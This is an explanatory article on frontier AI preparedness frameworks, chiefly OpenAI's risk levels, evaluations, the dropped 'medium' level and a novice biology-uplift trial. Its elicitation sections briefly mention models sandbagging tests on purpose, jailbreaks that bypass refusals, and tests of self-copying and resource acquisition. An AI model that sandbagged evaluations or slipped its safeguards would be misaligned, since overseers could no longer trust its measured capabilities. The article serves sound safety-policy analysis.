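# Preparedness frameworks for frontier AI: risk levels, the medium threshold, and when a product built on a model needs its own evaluation

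## What is a preparedness framework?

A preparedness framework is a policy that an AI developer writes and publishes, setting out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds a dangerous ability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, coined the name and capitalizes it when referring to its own policy. Anthropic calls its counterpart a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In these policies, developers chiefly promise to hold back a model that has a certain dangerous ability until certain protections are in place.

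These policies apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023, and Astra, which OpenAI tested in the summer of 2026, is a more recent example. The policies cover only a narrow range of harms. OpenAI (2023) described the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, as one part of a wider effort that also addresses bias, invented facts and misuse in general. A preparedness framework covers a chatbot that could talk a beginner through making a nerve agent, but not one that gives bad tax advice.

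### From a feared harm to a condition on release

The entry on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, follows a line of reasoning with four steps:

1. Name a severe harm. Here it is a rise in biological or chemical terror attacks by groups other than states, using threats that experts already know.
2. Describe the ability that would make the harm likely. Here a model would have to give a "novice", someone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating such a threat. OpenAI measures the help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so advice that a search engine already gave then does not count.
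3. Test whether the model has the ability.
4. Tie the result to conditions. If the model has the ability, OpenAI must put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it, and must meet a stricter standard of security while developing it.

A capability threshold is an ability that triggers consequences when a model has it, such as the ability to help a novice in this case. Since 2025, OpenAI has used two thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical, instead of its earlier four-level scale. High covers abilities that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open unprecedented routes.

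Preparedness frameworks assess a model's abilities because developers can test for them before release, whereas a terror attack can be observed only once it is too late to prevent. But inferring harm from an ability is only as reliable as the threat model, which describes who would do the damage and what stops them today. A model that supplies expert advice removes the obstacle for attackers who lack that advice, but mostly doesn't help those who lack materials. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, OpenAI reasons that much of the knowledge needed for nuclear weapons is secret and fissile material is hard to get, so it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

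Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI tracks a risk in full only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools available around 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or have no feasible remedy, which excludes large harms that build up slowly and that a society can notice and correct.

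### Tests, safeguards and system cards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than how pleasant or accurate it is in ordinary use. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, describes an example using GPT-4. Red-teamers (people whom a developer asks to probe a model for dangerous uses) researched a set of questions relevant to weapons with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. The research went faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and the information was no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon, but that it could change what information they would find. This comparison measures uplift, the improvement over what people could do with the tools they already had.

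Outside security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to read at once, but was poor at turning them into working attacks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources without help, and found them ineffective.

A negative result of this kind may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers. Elicitation means getting past such obstacles to the model's full ability. In its 2023 framework, for example, OpenAI planned to test versions with extra training for a particular misuse and no safeguards, as well as versions with carefully tailored prompts. Even so, in its 2026 governance document OpenAI treats a one-time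 elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because prompting techniques and the software around the model keep improving.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk once a model has a dangerous ability. For example, after the GPT-4 tests, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests about cyberattacks. The range of safeguards has since grown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers four kinds: training a model to behave as its developers intend (alignment), restricting the files, tools and networks it can reach (sandboxing), blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. These safeguards don't necessarily make the model less capable. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so someone who gets around the refusal can be as dangerous as if the model had never been trained to refuse.

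The developer reports the results in a system card, a public document on the testing, risks and safeguards of a release. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) identifies the model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. The card is usually outsiders' main evidence that a developer has followed its framework, but the developer writes it and chooses which tests to run and describe.

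### The model and the product

Strictly speaking, a model is a set of weights, the numbers produced by training. On its own, it only turns an input into an output. To search the web, run a program or send a message, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and some memory and runs it in a loop. In a research assistant, for example, the scaffold passes the model a question, then runs each search query the model generates and returns the results until the model produces a report. Users receive a product, which consists of the model and its scaffold, tools, access rules and safeguards.

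OpenAI runs its models in widely varying surroundings. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese newspaper's account of the November document, describes a research set-up in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. It also reports that OpenAI's employees start using a new model in their daily work before its public release. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards moving a model out of the sandbox as a major change in risk, even though the move doesn't change the model's weights.

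The capability thresholds reflect this unevenly. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity begins with a "tool-augmented model", and its Critical threshold for biology includes a model that someone could connect to laboratory equipment, so both already cover part of a product. The High threshold for biology mentions tools only as the 2021 baseline for comparison, not as something the model might use. OpenAI has also published findings under the framework for both models and products built on them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version, lists GPT-4o and o1 beside Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and deep research, an agent that writes research reports. The four-step logic does not determine whether a product needs its own evaluation once its model has had one. That depends on how much the added parts change what the product can do.

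### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape in 2023, when the research organisation METR proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". METR grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4 at the Alignment Research Center. Under such a policy, a company would keep building stronger models only as long as its protective measures kept pace with what the models could do. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year.

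OpenAI had a partial forerunner in a joint board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability and first did so for GPT-4. The board decided only whether to deploy a model, not whether to train it. When OpenAI announced a fuller policy in October 2023, it said it would not borrow the word "scaling" because abilities can jump without a large increase in model size, for instance through better algorithms. The beta version of the policy followed on 18 December 2023. It covered cybersecurity, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy, and it set up the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the evidence and advises the leadership. OpenAI called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative" because so little was known.

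Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, a group of leading developers voluntarily promised governments that they would each publish one. OpenAI (2025) cited its framework in an update on those commitments before the next summit, in Paris, and published the second version two months later, on 15 April 2025.

Legal requirements have since followed in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice offers a way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety and security framework. METR (2025) hosts a framework document geared to the European code, which covers incident response, record keeping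 and the events that should prompt an update. A developer that sells in both markets can therefore no longer treat having a framework as voluntary, though it still chooses much of the content.

### Why OpenAI has two documents

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains to regulators how the company meets the Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force as the "foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the gravest risks. Its role, at least on paper, is to record what the company has decided to do, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

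The documents differ most visibly in what they count as severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* describes it in a footnote as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". The 2025 version keeps the dollar figure but changes "many individuals" to the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI says it set the bar high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms by other means. The governance document has a far lower bar, which includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to 1 billion dollars of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

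| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the most severe risks | Compliance with California's act and the EU code |
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage from one incident |
| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control |
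| Other risks | Five research areas, among them long-range autonomy | Harmful manipulation, with no tiers so far |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Dependence on legal compute thresholds | No | Yes |

If "thousands" means at least two thousand and "hundreds of billions" means at least two hundred billion, the governance document's newer threshold is at least 40 times lower for deaths and at least 200 times lower for financial damage. A cyberattack that cost its victims 5 billion dollars and killed nobody would count as severe under the governance document but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

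The governance document's lower bar for harm does not bring stricter capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, even though a model needs less ability to help kill 50 people than to help kill thousands. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including the novice and the 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. The top tier for cyberattacks also matches its counterpart. In these areas, the lower figures therefore matter more for which risks OpenAI has to weigh and document than for when a model counts as dangerous. The list of risks did change, however. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the governance document includes a related risk, harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it.

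Both documents remained after OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had run the older one, in late July 2026. OpenAI spread the team's work over other groups, according to a *Financial Times* story that the Russian site iXBT relayed in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The framework's upper threshold had its first serious test days later, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were now reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first.

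## How does a developer decide which level a model has reached?

OpenAI's staff weighed evaluation results and expert opinion in rating Astra a Critical model, rather than relying on a single test score. The Preparedness Framework gives no formula for combining the two. Under the 2025 version, automated tests come first, followed by a written report, closer study where the results leave doubt, and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also test for described abilities, but the developers set different thresholds.

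### Which risks get a level at all

OpenAI first chooses which risks to rate a model on. It applies the five criteria described earlier: a plausible path to harm, measurable abilities, severity, novelty, and harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. Risks that meet all five become "Tracked Categories", which have High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI does not assign levels to some serious risks. Nuclear weapons are severe enough, but OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It therefore put them on a second list, "Research Categories", which have no thresholds. It dropped persuasion from its tracked risks because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also split the old category of model autonomy, keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but moving a model's ability to act alone over long periods, or to copy itself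 and survive, to the research list because the threat models were still immature. A risk may therefore lack a level because OpenAI cannot yet measure it, not because OpenAI considers it small.

OpenAI writes a threat model for each tracked category and derives the category's thresholds from it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves each threat model. A threshold describes something a model could do or help a person do, such as enabling a novice to create a known biological threat. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI needs a way to judge from test scores whether a model has reached a threshold.

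### From test scores to a recommendation

Before release, OpenAI runs every model that the framework covers through automated tests it calls Scalable Evaluations. Each test measures a proxy for a dangerous ability, meaning something easier to test that should rise and fall with that ability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, which is a score at which the model may have reached High or Critical. Setting it in advance makes it harder for a team that wants to release a model to raise the threshold after seeing the score. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell from it how cautious they are.

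Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group interprets them, such as a weakness in a test's method. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed a capability threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that might involve specialists probing the model, outside evaluators or a laboratory study.

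OpenAI uses two kinds of test because it now releases models too often to run a laboratory study for each one. The automated tests screen models, and the deep dives investigate worrying results. The listed options don't include clearing a high-scoring model without further study, but the list is open-ended, and OpenAI says the final decision depends on all the available evidence. The group could, for example, discount a high score if it found that the test was flawed.

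The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It says its determinations at these stages "may be reviewed" with the group, which suggests that not all of them are reviewed this way.

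### Why testers use a model that rarely refuses

OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It therefore tests with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available, and uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a test question on safety grounds. This may require a separate variant, because the public version has been trained to refuse.

A low score from the public version of a model could reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, and an attacker might get around the refusals with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to bypass them. Once the developer knows what the model can do without refusals, it can judge separately whether the safeguards are strong enough. The testing should also match the access that users will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, for instance, its testers should try training the model further,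 because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.

The result is still only a lower bound, since testers try a limited number of prompts, tools and training methods and record the best score:

best score among the methods tried ≤ best score among all possible methods

An attacker who later finds a better method can get the same model to exceed its recorded score. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account and watches for new techniques, but it gives no standard margin to add to a score.

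Testers can also miss well-known methods. In a 2024 review, reproduced in its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps.

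A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

### The biological threshold and the tests that stand in for it

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they succeed in making a weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that.

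OpenAI instead tests parts of the process. Domain experts have written evaluations for five stages, from the first idea to release, and these include tests of how well a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work. Other tests measure how well the model uses relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. OpenAI prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but not at biology could therefore be rated too low.

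The wording of the threshold also leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI does not define "meaningful" help by a number, such as a doubling of a novice's chance of success. The governance document of May 2026 gives examples. OpenAI places a model in Tier 1 if it finds relevant papers, gives general information that only an expert could act on, or troubleshoots common problems. In Tier 2, which corresponds to High, the model's help is like talking to a specialist, is hard for a layperson to find elsewhere and leads to successful troubleshooting. But Tier 1 also includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, so the boundary depends on how much the guidance helps the person following it.

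A model with a high test score could therefore still fail to help someone carry out a terror attack. The model must be able to explain a procedure to someone who doesn't know what to ask, that person must carry it out by hand, and the steps must together produce a working weapon. The person must also obtain materials and equipment and keep the work secret. A proxy test that covers only the model's knowledge cannot show how often a person would fail at the later steps.

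### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site, an organization in Massachusetts, examined one of these links by testing whether AI models help beginners do the physical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

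Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no procedures. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

This design comes fairly close to the conditions in OpenAI's High threshold. The participants resemble the novices in that threshold, and the internet without AI tools resembles its 2021 baseline. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

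The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI access cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI access multiplying it by more than two and a half.

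The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI models and 18.8% without, or about 31 and 14 people. Given the low success rate in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

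Other results suggest that AI access helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that AI access is unlikely to multiply the success rate by more than about 2.6 on average. But they added this analysis afterwards because of the low completion rates, so it deserves less confidence than a result from their original plan.

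The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Many of the benchmarks on which models outperform experts use questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask before the model's knowledge is useful.

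The trial does not settle what current models can do. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, or as an estimate for models with extra scaffolding and tools. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the steps into one process, so a novice working alone would face further difficulties. Two of the trial's funders sat on its advisory board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

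The trial is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof of meaningful help, but a much weaker reason to give a newer model a low rating. Even a precise estimate of 1.42 would not show whether a model had reached High, because OpenAI has not said how large an effect counts as meaningful.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Proxy tests are more useful for ruling a threshold out than for showing that a model has reached it. If a model performs poorly on basic troubleshooting questions, even with its refusals removed and good tools attached, it probably can't guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, which requires troubleshooting. A model that answers every question correctly has one of the abilities it needs, but a novice using it might still fail for the reasons seen in the trial.

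OpenAI also says in its governance document that a low score on some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Ruling out a threshold still depends on eliciting the model's capabilities well.

As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the developer gradually loses its evidence that they are safe without gaining proof that they are dangerous. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as though it had, as a precaution. It did this for biology with ChatGPT agent, a product it released in July 2025.

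In August, OpenAI announced a precautionary finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. By 1 September, 25 days later, it had run more evaluations and confirmed the rating.

The argument for precaution is that rating a model too low could do more harm than rating it too high. Wrongly rating a model High in biology may block some legitimate researchers or delay a release. But if OpenAI wrongly rates the model below High, it may help attackers because it lacks the safeguards that the framework requires.

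The drawback is that a High rating may now mean either that OpenAI has good evidence of the ability or only that its tests could no longer rule it out. Two models with the same rating may therefore differ a great deal in what they can do, and a model newly rated High is not necessarily a sudden advance on the one before it. Readers of a system card need to check which finding the developer is reporting.

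### How the scales of other developers compare

Anthropic originally organized its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of increasingly strict sets of protections. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to move to a stricter set, such as ASL-3. The levels therefore described safeguards, unlike OpenAI's High and Critical levels, which describe a model's abilities.

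Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections but is no longer organized around levels. It lists capability thresholds, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one, so the policy calls for a strong argument that the resulting risks are low. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report covering all its publicly released models every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on it.

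Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, which Anthropic's 2026 system cards call CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use existing kinds of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, so findings from before and after that date may not be comparable.

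Google DeepMind's counterpart to a threshold is a "critical capability level". The company uses early-warning tests with an alert score meant to show that a model may reach such a level before the next round of testing. This approach resembles OpenAI's use of indicative thresholds but puts more emphasis on the time between tests. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework had levels for both biological and cyber risks.

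OpenAI and Anthropic agree most closely on help for novices, and least on cyberattacks:

| Ability | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (version 3.4) | Do they correspond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | High; compared with the tools of 2021 | CB-1; the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage | Largely |
| Helping skilled people create new weapons | Critical; the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | CB-2; the model replaces rare expertise for a well-funded team | Partly |
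| Making a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention | Critical | No separate threshold | No |
| Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | High | No cyber threshold | No |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention | Critical | No cyber threshold | No |

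Even in the first row, the wording differs. Anthropic includes using the weapon as well as making it, and does not state a baseline year. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI names no baseline. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's, even if both companies ran the same tests and believed the results.

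The difference is larger in cybersecurity, where a result like Astra's puts a model at OpenAI's highest level, but no cyber result alone can take a model across one of Anthropic's listed thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure but expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI drew its thresholds, especially in cybersecurity.

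The two companies also measure AI's contribution to AI research differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a pace, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. One of Anthropic's tests is whether progress in AI capabilities has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Because this progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold yearly gain in effective scale (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) becomes an 81-fold gain.

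Anthropic's threshold applies even if the company only expects such a doubling. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By November, the outside reviewer METR had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

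Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock-market filing, in which the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said with some uncertainty that this model, its newest released one, had not itself met the threshold.

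## What did "medium risk" mean, and why was the level dropped?

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds come from an earlier scale with four levels. From December 2023 until April 2025, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Low meant that a category was not yet a significant problem, and critical marked the greatest concern. Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model. OpenAI wanted several levels so that it could respond early to a growing threat and choose suitable safeguards.

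### The line between medium and high

OpenAI defined the levels separately for each category. In simplified form, a model reached medium or high if it could do the following:

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Make skilled attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed | Find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them without human help, or carry out such an attack from a detailed strategy |
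| CBRN | Meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or meaningfully help anyone with basic training create a threat |
| Persuasion | Match typical human content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Match a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, or complete well-specified coding tasks on a small or artificial codebase | Carry out open-ended, new machine-learning tasks on a real company codebase that bring the model significantly closer to improving itself |

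The degree of danger that "medium" stood for varied by category. In persuasion, a model only had to be as persuasive as ordinary human writing, or as a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared the effect to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would help scammers as well as political campaigns. In cybersecurity, a model had to speed up work that few people can do and that they generally learn from experience.

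In the CBRN category, the boundary between medium and high depended mainly on who could use the model's help. For example, a model that supplies practical know-how missing from textbooks is medium risk if this helps a trained virologist make a known pathogen, and high risk if it enables someone who has taken only an introductory biology course to make one. OpenAI considered the risk at medium limited because experts already have the knowledge and a reputation. At high, many more people could attempt an attack.

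A model was also rated high if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw weak new threats as an early sign of catastrophic ones. A model rated low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A model rated critical could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known one, or complete the whole process itself through connected equipment.

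### What a medium rating allowed

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice in every category. The pre-mitigation rating came from versions without safeguards, which OpenAI tailored to bring out the dangerous ability. For the post-mitigation rating, it ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Two rules then applied to the post-mitigation rating:

- OpenAI could release a model only if it was at medium or below.
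- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it was at high or below.

Under these rules, OpenAI could still release a model rated high risk before mitigation if safeguards brought it down to medium. Restricting access to trusted parties might count as a safeguard. If safeguards brought a critical model down only to high, OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it. OpenAI also had to tighten its security against theft by the time a model reached high before mitigation, because anyone who stole the model might get around its safeguards.

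A model's overall rating was the highest of its category ratings, as OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains:

overall rating = max(cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy)

A single high rating made a model high overall, however low its other ratings were. This makes sense for a rule about release, because one dangerous ability is enough to cause severe harm. But it also meant that a model that only just reached medium in one category had the same overall rating as one that was clearly at medium in all four.

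### How models moved into medium

GPT-4o's text narrowly reached medium risk in persuasion. OpenAI measured how articles and chatbots produced with the model changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough for medium under the thresholds OpenAI had registered before the tests.

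OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice low risk for persuasion. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI also rated the model low in the other three categories. In 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, for example, it completed some of the steps but never a whole task.

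OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but the public learned of these ratings months later. Crowley (2024), in *OpenAI's GPT-4o*, reported the system card's release on 9 August.

On 31 January 2025, in the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) gave medium ratings in three categories to o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering:

| Category | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
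| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low (biological threats) | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium |
| Overall | Medium | Medium |

An earlier model in OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models had probably reached medium in CBRN before o3-mini did. OpenAI lists closer monitoring for CBRN and persuasion, which it added because of their medium ratings, among the safeguards it had introduced with the series, separately from those that were new for o3-mini.

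The evidence on biology fits the definition of medium fairly well. Seven biology experts spent a week answering questions about biological threats with a version of o3-mini that didn't refuse. All of them found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, although it sometimes gave wrong details. That version scored 18% on a set of questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, compared with 42% for the median scientist with a PhD. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

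OpenAI had less direct evidence for rating o3-mini below high. None of the biological evaluations it lists measured how much the model helped novices. Instead, OpenAI argued that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. The later trial with 153 novices supports that argument for mid-2025 models, but OpenAI did not have its results when it rated o3-mini.

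o3-mini was the first model to reach medium in autonomy, because of its better coding and research engineering. It stayed below high because it did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. In persuasion, its arguments were about as convincing as human-written text on the same topics but no better than those of top human writers. Cybersecurity was the last category to reach medium, in February 2025 with deep research.

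### Were the lower levels really unused?

About two months later, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which dropped the two lower levels. OpenAI explained in the change log that these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

The wording of the 2023 framework largely supports this. None of its specific safeguards became compulsory at medium. The security requirement and the ban on release began at high, and the ban on further development began at critical. The release rule allowed models rated "medium or below", so moving from low to medium did not affect whether OpenAI could release a model. A forum post about the GPT-4o card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, had already remarked that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all".

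When a rating moved to medium, OpenAI had to consider the new rating but did not have to add any particular protection. The Preparedness team kept a scorecard of the ratings, and a proposed change to it could go to the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership.

OpenAI's account of its work on o3-mini is harder to reconcile with its explanation that the lower levels were not involved. Less than three months before giving that explanation, OpenAI was using those levels to justify precautions and sort evidence. It wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards partly because of o3-mini's three medium ratings. In its testing, ten nuclear and radiological experts trained to apply the four CBRN levels rated 123 conversations with a version of o3-mini that didn't refuse. They rated 61 low, 54 medium and 8 high, and later reviewers lowered all eight high ratings.

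With o3-mini, OpenAI introduced new measures against cyberattackers, including tracking and disrupting high-priority groups, even though it rated the model low risk in cybersecurity. It evidently didn't need a medium rating to respond to a model's growing abilities. Most plausibly, a medium rating gave OpenAI a reason to add safeguards but never required it to. OpenAI could have rated a model medium, done nothing more, and still complied with the release rule.

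### What the public lost

In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the change. He granted that the lower levels might have had no function, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release medium-risk models, and any decent model was by then at least medium risk in some category. But he found that the levels helped people think about how dangerous different models were and made it possible to show this in a clear chart.

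Mowshowitz had used the scale this way himself in an earlier assessment of GPT-4 Turbo. He turned the levels into numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for critical, and estimated the model at 2.1 in cybersecurity, just into medium. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o, a newer model, low in that category. Because both used the same published definitions, a reader could see that they disagreed and look up what about. With only High and Critical left, both would say only that either model was below High.

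The history of the ratings also supports him. In August 2024, OpenAI reported one borderline medium rating for GPT-4o, and by the end of February 2025 it had reported medium ratings in all four categories. Readers could see from the scorecards that OpenAI's models were becoming more capable of harm in several ways at once. On the present scale, the same scorecards would have shown no change. OpenAI had made a similar point about o3-mini, writing that the model's ability to help experts might be a "leading indicator of future developments".

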